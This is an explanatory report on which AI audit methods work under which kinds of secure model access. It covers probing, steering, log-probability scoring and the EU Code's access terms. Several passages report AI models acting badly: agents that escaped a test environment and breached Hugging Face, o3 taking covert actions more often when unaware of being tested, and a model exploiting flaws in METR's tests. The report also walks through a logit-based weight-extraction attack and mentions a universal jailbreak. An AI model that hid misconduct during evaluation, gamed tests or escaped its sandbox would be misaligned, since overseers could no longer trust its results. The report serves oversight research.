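# Which AI audit methods can run under which kinds of secure model access

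## What each audit method asks of a model

An AI audit is a structured test of an AI model, or of the company behind it, for risks such as dangerous abilities, bias or deception. The auditor is a person or organization outside the company. The developer is the company that trained the model and holds its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with the weights can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards, so most developers of leading commercial models keep the weights on their own machines and give auditors more limited access. For a long time, auditors usually had the most limited access, which let them only send prompts and read the replies. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, described outside audits of closed models this way, and *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) described them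 in much the same way.

### A model as a chain of layers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, often several dozen. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with its own weights to produce a new list. These intermediate numbers are called activations. The model then outputs a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. One run from input to logits is called a forward pass. A fixed formula called softmax converts the logits into probabilities, and the software uses these to draw a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

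A network with three weights can illustrate activations, logits and log-probabilities. Its input is 2, and its one hidden layer has a single weight of 0.5, so the activation is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The network can output only two tokens, "yes" and "no", which have output weights of 3 and 1. Multiplying the activation by these weights gives logits of 3 and 1. Softmax raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives "yes" a probability of 0.88 and "no" 0.12. The log-probabilities are the natural logarithms of these, −0.13 and −2.13. They differ by 2, as the logits do.

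A gradient measures how much a chosen quantity changes per small change in another number. For example, if h is the activation, the lead of "yes" over "no" is 3h − h = 2h. The gradient of the lead with respect to h is therefore 2, so raising h by 0.1 raises the lead by 0.2. The gradient with respect to the hidden weight is 4, because the lead is twice h and h is twice that weight.

### Seven operations and the methods built on them

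An auditor's work on a model comes down to a handful of basic operations.

1. **Sample text.** Send a prompt and receive tokens; in the toy network, "yes" about seven times in eight.
2. **Read next-token scores**, as logits or log-probabilities.
3. **Read activations**, the 1 in the middle of the toy network.
4. **Write activations**, that is, overwrite them during a forward pass. Setting the 1 to −1 turns the logits into −3 and −1, and "yes" drops to 12 percent.
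5. **Compute gradients** with respect to the input, an activation or a weight.
6. **Update weights**, usually by small steps that the gradients indicate. Cutting the hidden weight from 0.5 to 0.4 shrinks the lead of "yes" from 2 to 1.6.
7. **Read weights**: 0.5, 3 and 1. Anyone who knows these and the layout of the network can rebuild it elsewhere and do everything else on the list without asking.

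The list is not a ladder. A commercial training service can update a model's weights for a customer who never sees an activation.

Sampling requires only that the auditor can send prompts and judge the replies. Logit analysis also needs the next-token scores, which show how close the model came to an answer it did not give. Probing needs activations, which the auditor uses to train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise a property such as deception. Activation steering adds a direction to the activations or removes one while the model is writing, so it needs write access. It usually needs read access too, because the auditor has to find the direction first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that breaks activations into a large set of features, few of them active at once, and training one takes a very large number of activations. Gradient-based attacks use gradients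 with respect to the input to search for a prompt that makes the model fail. Fine-tuning trains the model further, which can bring back abilities that safety training had suppressed. It needs gradients and weight updates, but the auditor does not have to see either.

None of these methods requires an auditor to read the weights. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists weight differencing, which directly compares the weights of two versions of a model, among the tools of an investigator with full access. Even this comparison could run on the developer's machine and return only its result.

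### Running code beside the weights, and holding them

Auditors can do most of what they want by running computations on a model's weights, without having a copy of them. Casper and colleagues use "de facto white-box" access to mean that the auditor can run any process on the model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters. In their table of audit techniques, de facto and full white-box access differ only in whether the auditor can copy the parameters. Both allow gradient attacks, fine-tuning and work on the model's internal mechanisms.

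Several kinds of infrastructure aim for this middle position. A remote API keeps the model on the developer's servers and answers requests over a network, offering whatever functions the developer has built in. An enclave is a hardware-protected environment whose memory even the machine's operator should be unable to read, and it can produce an attestation, a signed report of which code it is running. Cryptographic schemes use mathematics for secrecy, either by proving facts about a computation on hidden weights or by computing on encrypted data. With on-site access, the auditor works on a machine at the developer's premises. With unrestricted weights, by contrast, the auditor has a copy on hardware they control, and nobody approves the code or limits the output.

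The near-equality in that table depends on the phrase "any process". Real arrangements come with conditions, and three of them determine how much of the near-equality remains.

One constraint is egress, meaning the data that leaves the secure environment and the rules that limit it. Weights can leak through outputs. An auditor who knows that the toy network's input was 2 and sees an activation of 1 can divide to get the hidden weight. Weights are much harder to recover from real models, but Casper and colleagues say that the products of weights and activations may allow someone to reconstruct the parameters, though sharing a small subset of weights is probably harmless. The volume of data also matters. A layer 8,000 numbers wide, stored at two bytes a number, yields 16 kilobytes of activations per token, or 16 gigabytes for a million tokens. A probe that runs beside the model can reduce each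 reply to one score, so under a tight egress limit, probing may be feasible only if the auditor can train and run the probe inside the secure environment.

Access terms also differ in who approves the auditor's code. An API with a fixed menu needs no such approval because the auditor submits no code. Where auditors can run their own programs, someone usually has to check that the programs don't smuggle out the model's weights. If the developer does the checking, it learns what the tests are and can adjust the model's behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

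The last question is whether the auditor can choose each test after seeing the previous result. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe this adaptive choice of queries as a part of an auditor's authority that should be measured separately. Tracing an odd reply back through the model's layers requires a series of such choices, which auditors can't make if they are limited to a single pre-approved batch of tests. Casper and colleagues discuss a partial remedy, in which auditors develop their tests on a mock model with full access and then submit them to run on the real one. Auditors can use the mock model to find bugs in their tests, but not to discover unexpected behavior in the real model.

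Working on site does not guarantee any of these terms. After OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers investigated at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could not query the main model involved.

### The existing scales of access

Casper and colleagues took the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing. Black-box access means choosing inputs and studying outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as next-token probabilities or some activations. White-box access is full access to the model, including its weights, its gradients and the ability to fine-tune it. They treat access to documents, code and training data as a separate category, called "outside-the-box" access.

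The paper argues against black-box audits on the grounds that no auditor can cover the space of possible inputs, so the results depend on which prompts the auditor thought of. Prompts can reveal a failure, but no finite number of them can rule one out without further assumptions. The paper's example is sycophancy, the tendency to flatter a user's views. A batch of even-handed replies to conservative and liberal users is weak evidence that the model does not tailor its answers to the user's politics. The evidence would be much stronger if no classifier could tell from the model's activations which kind of user was speaking.

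How much deeper access helps depends on what the audit is measuring. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers and had simulated auditors estimate each one's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups. With reasonably large probes, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, as expected for a measure that depends only on the model's outputs.

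*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) turned the three colours into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which combines model access with information about the model and time to work. In May 2026, a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, adopted these levels in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). The report also treats reading a model's internals and writing to them as separate types of access. It rates the risk of model theft as high for read access and the risk of tampering as high for write access, which it judges the riskiest type overall. Part of the danger of write access depends on what happens after the test, because a fine-tuned copy that the developer deletes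 never reaches a user.

The three schemes share a vocabulary and disagree about what it covers.

| What the auditor gets | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Hurel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought (the model's written reasoning before its answer) | not placed | AL1 | AL2 |
| Log-probabilities | grey-box | AL2 | AL2 |
| Some activations, read only | grey-box | grey-box, but missing from AL2 | AL2 |
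| Fine-tuning on the auditor's own data | white-box | AL2 | AL2 |
| Fine-tuning with the auditor's own loss function | white-box | AL3 | not separated |
| Gradients | white-box | AL3 | AL3 |
| The weights themselves | white-box, not de facto white-box | not listed | AL3 |

Fine-tuning best shows the trouble with classifying access as black-box, grey-box or white-box. Casper and colleagues count it as white-box. Charnock and colleagues count training on custom data as grey-box, and training with a custom loss function, the formula that defines what training should achieve, as white-box. Fine-tuning through a service has no natural place on a single scale from shallow to deep access, because it lets the auditor change the weights but see only text. A report that an audit had "grey-box access" therefore leaves open whether the auditor could fine-tune the model or see any activations. Dehghantanha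 and Homayoun, who study investigations after an incident, use grey-box to mean access to logs, prompts and records of tool use, with no view of the model's internals. They call the scheme "a coarse procedural shorthand", which seems right.

Even "reading activations" is too broad a category for some purposes. Goyal and colleagues replaced the three levels with a finer scale that starts with text, then adds log-probabilities, then hidden layers one at a time from the output end. They trained probes to detect lies by four open-weight language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random lie above a random honest reply (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Adding the first hidden layer raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer raised it by 0.01 or less. Probes with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly better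 than the 0.90 reached with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer. So for this audit, a developer could withhold nearly all of the activations with little effect on the auditor's results.

That would be a mistake in a different audit, in which the same researchers tested whether a developer had secretly swapped in the model's response to another input. There, the layer nearest the input, which is the last to be opened on their access scale, still added 0.05. The models were small classifiers, so the figure may not hold for large models. The lie-detection result also has limits. Even with full access and the most data, the probes fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie absent from their training. For one kind of lie, probes given access to hidden layers did worse than probes given only log-probabilities.

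The AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) are easily confused with these levels, but they grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, which depends only partly on access.

### The wording of the EU Code of Practice

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk under the AI Act. Signatories commit to giving evaluation teams adequate access to the model, including, where "appropriate", "model activations, gradients, logits" or similar raw scores, chains of thought, and the model version with the fewest safety measures. The commitment extends to independent outside auditors unless the model is similar to one already judged safe, or the developer searched early for a qualified auditor and found none.

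The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match their access levels to those three standards, so the minimum is AL1, which gives no access to activations or gradients. They placed AL3 beyond the state of the art because, as of January 2026, they knew of no outside auditor who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. This matching is their interpretation, and they expect it to change.

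The access clause does not mention writing activations or handing over weights. Elsewhere, the Code lists fine-tuning as one example of how to draw out a model's full abilities. The access clause also lets developers weigh the security risk of deeper access. Judging by the security appendix, an auditor could face background checks for people who might gain access to unreleased weights, security review of any software interface that gives access to them, limits on the rate of output and, "as appropriate", attested enclaves.

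## Remote text APIs: sampling, log-probabilities and edited reasoning

Most outside auditors get the kind of access that is easiest to grant, a remote endpoint that returns text and sometimes next-token scores. The limits of this access are partly statistical and partly set by which optional features the developer agrees to enable.

### What a clean run of samples shows

Suppose an auditor collects n independent replies and none shows the behaviour under test. If the true rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the rate at which that chance equals 5 percent. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small, because ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p. After 1,000 replies without the behaviour, the rate could still be 0.3 percent, or 3,000 cases a day for a model that answers a million requests a day. By the same equation, an auditor needs about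 300,000 replies for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 replies.

Sampling 300,000 short replies is affordable, since at 500 tokens each they total 150 million tokens, or $1,500 at $10 per million. Sampling that many agent runs would be far too expensive. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt when it tested GPT-5.5 on simulated network attacks. The model completed one of the simulations in 1 of 10 attempts, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.3 to 45 percent for the success rate.

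With n samples, an auditor cannot distinguish between rates far below 1/n. The estimate is almost always zero whether the true probability is 10^-10 or 10^-20 (*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, 2024). The upper bound computed from the samples also applies only to prompts like the ones the auditor sent, and only if the grader misses nothing in the replies.

Many audits take one reply per prompt, so they usually miss harmful replies that a model gives only rarely. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely reply, it answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 replies per request, 74 percent of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6 percent but rose to 64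 percent, a difference between the models that the single-reply test missed. An automated judge graded the replies, and even a tiny error rate matters at this volume. If every reply were harmless, a judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would still mark 63 percent of requests as having a harmful answer. The real error rate was probably much lower, because the same judge marked only 18 percent of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B.

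More selective sampling can find rarer behaviours through text alone. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with random prompts and keeps the fraction with the worst replies. It then makes small variations on those prompts, discards any whose replies are not bad enough to meet the cutoff, and repeats with a stricter cutoff. Multiplying the fractions from each round gives the estimated probability of the target behaviour. If two rounds each keep the worst tenth, and 40 percent of the next set reaches the target, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.004. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations and worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

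On those two commercial models, though, the researchers tested only one behaviour, excessively long replies. Length varies by degrees, so the search can move towards prompts that produce longer replies. A lie or an act of sabotage may have no partial versions to guide the search. The prompts are also strings of tokens generated from random numbers, and Eshra and colleagues caution that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use.

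### Scoring a fixed answer

With log-probabilities an auditor can measure a rare answer without waiting for it to turn up. The model gives each token a probability that depends on everything before it, so the probability of a whole answer is a product:

P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

If the four tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.001, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, the whole answer has a probability of one in 100,000. In natural logarithms, −6.9, −2.3, −0.7 and −1.6 add up to −11.5. If the auditor supplies the answer together with the prompt, the model scores every position in one forward pass, so a single request gives a probability that would take several hundred thousand samples to estimate.

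This requires an endpoint that scores text the auditor wrote, not just text the model generated. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI withdrew this option from its API in 2023. If an endpoint lets the auditor begin the model's reply, they can still feed in the answer one token at a time and read the next token's score. But an endpoint that lists only the few most likely tokens may omit the one the auditor needs, such as the 0.001-probability token above.

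With exact probabilities, auditors can also forecast how a model will behave on more prompts than they tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) computed the probability p that each prompt would elicit a given output, and converted it to a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest p among 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The forecasts assume that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers did, but an attacker who adapts will send different ones.

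Scoring helps much less when the auditor cares about a class of behaviours. A dangerous instruction can be worded in countless ways, and the probability of the class is the sum over all of them. Scoring one wording gives only a lower bound, possibly a very low one. To estimate the probability of any useful instructions, Jones and colleagues sampled instead, drawing at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts.

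Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, which took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain counting. They drew replies from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then weighted each harmful reply by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the copy's. A reply with a probability of 1 in 10 from the copy and 1 in 10,000 from the original counts as a thousandth of a case. But the method needs the original model's token probabilities for each reply, and the researchers made the copy by steering activations, which a text endpoint does not allow.

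Hidden reasoning causes a different problem. Many current models write a long chain of thought before they answer, so the probability of an answer is an average over every chain the model might have written:

P(answer | prompt) = sum over all chains r of P(r | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, r)

One forward pass gives the last factor for one chain. An auditor could sample 1,000 chains, score the answer after each and average the results. This works well if the answer is still uncertain when the chain ends, but fails if the chain has already determined it. Suppose one chain in 100,000 contains a decision to lie, and after any other chain the lie has a probability of 10^-12. A sample of 1,000 chains will probably include no such decision, so the average will be near 10^-12 when the true probability is about 10^-5. The auditor still needs 300,000 samples, and the estimate from 1,000 looks more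 precise than it is. Skipping the reasoning and scoring the answer directly does not help, because that measures how the model behaves without reasoning first.

### Why developers hold back the scores

Next-token scores reveal something about the weights. In the toy network of the previous section, the last layer multiplied one activation by output weights of 3 and 1, so the logits have a ratio of 3 to 1 for every prompt. Anyone who sees a few pairs of logits can infer that the network has a single hidden activation and that its output weights have the same ratio. They cannot determine the size of the weights, because weights of 3 and 1 with an activation of 1 produce the same logits as weights of 6 and 2 with an activation of 0.5.

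Carlini and colleagues did the same to commercial models. A model's last layer is a matrix W, which multiplies a hidden vector to produce the logits. W has one row for each token in the vocabulary, perhaps 100,000, and one column for each number in the hidden vector, usually a few thousand. An attacker collects the logits for many prompts and stacks them side by side. The rank of this stack, its number of independent columns, stops growing when it reaches the length of the hidden vector, because every further set of logits is a combination of earlier ones. The rank therefore reveals the model's hidden width. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the method gave 2,047. Factoring the stack also yields W multiplied by an unknown square matrix.

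No commercial API the researchers knew of returned complete logits. Some returned log-probabilities for the top five tokens and accepted a "logit bias", a number customers could add to any token's score. The researchers recovered the whole list of token scores by using the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five and comparing them with a fixed fifth. They extracted the last layers of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct for $200 and estimated that extracting its last layer, which they did not do, would cost $2,000. OpenAI confirmed the widths. The attack still worked with the logit bias alone and no log-probabilities, but it cost more.

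The researchers saw no obvious way to reach a second layer and no immediate practical use for the first. OpenAI and Google nevertheless changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. There is less reason to withhold scores from an auditor than from an anonymous customer. An endpoint that scored any text would reopen the attack, but against a model of width 2,048, it would need more than 2,048 scores on each of more than 2,048 prompts, or over four million in all. A cap on scores per prompt would stop that. Carlini and colleagues point out that customers could evade such caps by opening many accounts, which a vetted auditor with one account cannot easily do.

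Ordinary customers have meanwhile lost access to log-probabilities on many newer models. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini models on Google's cloud platform in July 2025. By spring 2026, users in the Google forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported that log-probability requests to the Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro previews had stopped working. J_Kvt later reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, though the older 2.5 Flash still did.

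Whether OpenAI's API returns log-probabilities depends on whether the model is reasoning. A thread on its developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". A customer in another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, got log-probabilities from both of those models after setting their reasoning effort to "none". According to OpenAI's documentation, GPT-6 Sol still has that setting but GPT-6 Astra does not. If the rule on reasoning models still holds, ordinary customers cannot get log-probabilities from GPT-6 Astra, the stronger model.

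### Raw reasoning, fewer refusals and edited reasoning

Developers can make a text endpoint much more useful without exposing any numbers from inside the model. The simplest way is to include the raw chain of thought. Charnock and colleagues note that it helps an auditor distinguish a refusal or a deliberately weak performance from a real lack of ability.

An audit of GPT-5.5 by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, shows how much access to a model's reasoning can change the interpretation of a result. Apollo gave the model an incentive to score below 50 percent on a test, and the model scored 99.6 percent, apparently without sandbagging. But in 52 percent of those samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate awareness that it was in an alignment test, compared with none of the samples without the incentive. If Apollo had seen only the answers, it would have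 had no reason to doubt the result.

Refusals and filters obstruct audits in separate ways. OpenAI gave UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation a version of GPT-5.5 trained to refuse less, along with one representative of the launch model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-5.5 with content filters turned off, but the model still refused so often on one set of agent tasks that SecureBio could draw only limited conclusions from them.

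An API can also let the auditor edit the model's reasoning. The auditor deletes or inserts a passage in a chain of thought and has the model continue from the altered text. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes such an experiment, run with OpenAI on OpenAI's o3 model. The experiment measured covert actions, in which a model strategically misstates or hides information that its users or developers would want.

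| Change to o3's reasoning | Covert actions before | Covert actions after |
|---|---|---|
| Removed the passages about being tested | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| Inserted passages about being tested | 24.5% | 18.6% |

Editing the reasoning tests whether awareness causes good behaviour, whereas reading it shows only that the two occur together. Both changes moved behaviour in the expected direction. Removing the awareness nearly doubled the rate of covert actions, which suggests that an ordinary test of o3 would have understated it. The experiment does not give the rate in real use, because the model did not write the edited reasoning and deleting a passage may also have removed other considerations. Editing also cannot change awareness that never appears in the reasoning, and for that developers have steered activations instead.

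Editing the model's reasoning requires only text input and output, not access to activations or weights. Apollo Research points out that standard endpoints still do not offer it, so a developer has to enable it specially. An audit of o3 with "black-box access" may therefore lack this ability, and only an audit that had it could have found this effect.

### Cathy O'Neil's defence of black-box audits

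Cathy O'Neil, a professional algorithm auditor, thinks that people who demand deeper access misunderstand the auditor's job. In her mathbabe blog post *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), she rejected all five limitations of black-box audits listed in the paper by Casper and colleagues. In her view, an audit determines whether something is going wrong. If a health-care algorithm treats black patients badly, the auditor reports that, and engineers find the faulty component. She thinks auditors who also repaired systems would have a conflict of interest, because they would gain by finding problems, especially fixable ones.

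She is also unpersuaded by the complaint that black-box auditors have to guess which inputs to try. Her own audits use all the historical data she can get, so they examine how a system treated actual people. She doubts that anyone, including the programmers, really understands these algorithms, and she thinks explanations of them are nearly always nonsense. She does not care what a system's reasoning looks like if it consistently passes a well-designed set of discrimination tests.

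This is largely right for the systems she describes. A lending or hospital algorithm makes many similar decisions, leaves a record of them and does not detect when it is being audited. Goyal and colleagues' results on fairness gaps also support this, since more queries helped more than deeper access did. Her distinction between finding faults and fixing them also applies to audits with any kind of access.

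The argument relies on a record of the model's past behaviour and on consistent results being good evidence, and it weakens without either. A model awaiting release has no such record, and its auditors worry about some harms that nobody wants to wait to observe. They have to use samples instead, with the gaps in coverage already described. The o3 experiment also suggests that a model can pass tests partly because it recognises them, so consistent passes would be poor evidence about its conduct elsewhere. An auditor may then need the reasoning or the activations just to decide whether something is wrong, which is the question O'Neil assigns to auditors.

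Her preference for real data suggests a remedy that the argument over model internals tends to miss. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took users' conversations with its predecessor, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the final reply. It estimated, for example, that 0.056 percent of replies might break its harassment policy. Prompts from real users are less likely to look like tests. An outside auditor with a text endpoint has no such conversations, and access to them might be more useful than access to activations when auditing for common harms.

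### The GPT-5.5 safeguards that nobody outside could confirm

Even a text-only test depends on the developer providing the right system. UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against use in cyberattacks. In six hours, its experts developed a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that produced forbidden content for every malicious query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify that the final setup worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. OpenAI released the model in April 2026 and reported that the launch configuration blocked every serious jailbreak verified in its other outside testing campaigns.

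Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe. It objected that a trusted tester had found a serious flaw but could not check the fix, and that OpenAI alone decided whether to release the model. The article did not call the model dangerous, and it noted that monitoring and account bans offered some further protection.

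Deeper access to the model would not have closed this gap, because much of the protection sat outside the weights, in a classifier that picked out messages about cybersecurity and a second model that judged them and blocked the risky ones. UK AISI needed the finished configuration, time to attack it, and some assurance that the endpoint was serving that configuration. A text reply cannot provide that assurance, though the enclave test described later partly addresses the problem.

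A month later, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) set out what outside audits should report, including the claim under test, the exact model and safeguards, the tools, the budget, the checks for distorted results, and the harness (the software around a model that manages its tools, memory and retries). OpenAI says it gives auditors advice on drawing out a model's full ability. It says it also provides reasoning traces when auditors need them to assess deception, sandbagging or evaluation awareness. Apollo and METR, another organisation that tests models, have used such traces since GPT-5. OpenAI does not promise log-probabilities or activations in the playbook.

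The same model can get very different results depending on its token budget and which successes are counted. In UK AISI's simulated attacks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, and performance was still rising at the limit. OpenAI therefore wants such scores reported as lower bounds. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers threw out successes in which the model had exploited flaws in the tests.

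In a footnote, OpenAI leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Apollo Research says text is not enough to support claims about misalignment. It wants auditors to have at least raw reasoning, fine-tuning access and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. Where auditors can reasonably suspect sandbagging or evaluation awareness, it wants them to have activations by default too.

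## Remote access to activations: probing and steering on hosted models

Existing software lets outsiders read and change a model's activations over a network, but it mainly serves open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a free research service from Northeastern University, hosts models and runs experiments that users write with a Python library called NNsight. vLLM-Lens, which UK AISI released in April 2026, adds similar functions to vLLM, a popular program for running language models on servers. If a developer ran either system on a proprietary model, auditors could read and change the model's activations without holding its weights.

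### How a request reaches the activations

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe the route of an NNsight request.

1. The user's computer holds an outline of the model, with its layers but not its weights. The user writes code that refers to points in the outline, such as the output of a certain layer, and marks the results to keep.
2. NNsight does not run this code. It records the operations as a graph, including where each one takes numbers from the model and where it puts numbers back, and sends the graph to the server.
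3. The server already has the model loaded. If a large model occupies several machines, each machine receives the whole graph and applies it to its own slice of the weights.
4. The forward pass begins. Where the graph reads from the model, the server copies the activations into the user's operations. Where the graph writes to the model, the server substitutes the user's numbers, and the later layers continue from those.
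5. The server sends back the results that the user marked.

In one example, three lines of NNsight code set three neurons (single numbers inside a layer) in Llama-3.1-8B to 10. Given the prompt "The truth is the", the model then continues with "lie" instead of "truth".

An NNsight request can also compute gradients, update a copy of the weights or run a whole training loop, so a user can train a probe on the server. Keeping the work there saves time. Petals, an older service, sent activations to the user's computer for editing in the middle of the forward pass, then received the edited versions back. NDIF was much faster on the same hardware because it edited the activations on the server and returned only a final score.

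A request in *vLLM-Lens* (Cooney, 2026) is simpler because it is an ordinary text request with extra fields. One field lists the layers to read. Another supplies a vector to add, with the layers, token positions and strength to use. vLLM combines tokens from many users into one forward pass, so the plug-in identifies the tokens that belong to each request and reads or changes only those. It then returns the activations along with the text.

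A vLLM-Lens request contains only settings and numbers, so nobody has to approve any code. But the auditor's probe runs on the auditor's machine, so the activations have to leave the server. NNsight can return a single number instead of the activations, but its request is in effect a small program, which a developer would want to check before running it beside secret weights. NDIF does not face this problem with open models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think companies could adopt their system and keep their weights secret, but they did not test this.

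### The residual stream and what it leaves out

vLLM-Lens reads and writes only the residual stream. In most language models, a layer does not replace the list of numbers it receives for a token. It computes an update and adds it:

new list = old list + this layer's update

This running total is called the residual stream. If the list is (1, 2) and a layer's update is (0.5, −1), the next layer receives (1.5, 1). Every later layer draws on the running total, so it is a natural place to look for information that the model uses widely.

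The running total does not show how a layer arrived at its update. The three neurons in the "lie" example sit inside a layer, so vLLM-Lens cannot change them unless someone extends its code. It also does not return attention, which is how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. IBM's similar plug-in covers attention. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to detect prompt injection, in which text the model reads contains instructions meant to hijack it. The tool flags a prompt if selected parts of the model give little attention to the original instructions.

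### Speed and scale

UK AISI compared vLLM-Lens with other tools by generating 1,000 replies with a 30-billion-parameter model and saving one layer's activations for every token. vLLM-Lens was 8 times as fast as the standard Hugging Face library, 11 times as fast as the version of NNsight that runs on vLLM, and 45 times as fast as TransformerLens, a popular research tool. It was about 20 percent slower than vLLM running without saving activations. The comparison favoured vLLM-Lens somewhat because its developers had tuned it on the same computer cluster. The comparison did not include NNsight's remote service. A newer version of NNsight matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU but took 1.9 times as long on four.

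The plug-in also works on very large models. The developers ran three lie-detection probes over 371 test conversations on each of five models.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | GPUs | Time (min:sec) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 27 | 2 | 1:58 |
| GPT OSS | 120 | 4 | 1:56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 | 16 | 3:22 |
| GLM 5 | 745 | 20 | 5:43 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000 | 16 | 4:26 |

The Kimi run used about 1.2 GPU-hours, which would cost less than $4 at $3 an hour. Model size matters to auditors because small models may lack the behaviour they are looking for. For example, researchers have found awareness of being tested in Kimi K2.5 but not in smaller models.

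### Training and testing a linear probe

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of activations. If h is the list of activations for a token, the score is

s = w · h + b

where w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns the score into a probability.

To train a lie detector, the auditor collects replies labelled as lies or honest, runs each through the model, and saves the activations at one layer and one token. Software then adjusts w and b until lies get high probabilities and honest replies get low ones. A simpler method sets w to the average activations for lies minus the average for honest replies. If a model has only two activations, and they average (3, 2) for lies and (1, 2) for honest replies, w is (2, 0). The point halfway between the averages, (2, 2), scores 4, which can serve as the threshold. A new reply with activations (2.6,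 5) scores 5.2, so the probe labels it a lie.

Training a probe uses gradients, but only with respect to the probe's own weights, so read access to the model is enough.

Testing a linear probe matters more than training it, because a probe with 7,168 weights can almost always separate 5,000 examples perfectly, even if the labels were assigned at random. The auditor therefore has to score the probe on replies that were not in its training data, and preferably on kinds of lie that were not in it either. The second test is much harder, as Goyal and colleagues found with their lie-detection probes.

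Even a good probe can produce mostly false alarms when the behaviour it detects is rare. Suppose a probe flags 90 percent of lies and 1 percent of honest replies. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, then 100,000 replies contain 100 lies. The probe flags 90 of them and 999 honest replies, so only about 8 percent of its flags are correct.

### How much data has to leave the server

In a model with a hidden width of 7,168, one layer produces 7,168 numbers per token, or about 14.3 kilobytes at two bytes each. That layer's activations for one token from each of 10,000 examples total about 143 megabytes, which a 100-megabit-per-second connection can transfer in under 12 seconds.

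So probing works over a low-bandwidth connection if the auditor knows which token and layer to save. An auditor who is still searching for them needs far more data. Saving activations for all 500 tokens of each example would take 72 gigabytes at one layer and 4.3 terabytes across all layers of a 60-layer model.

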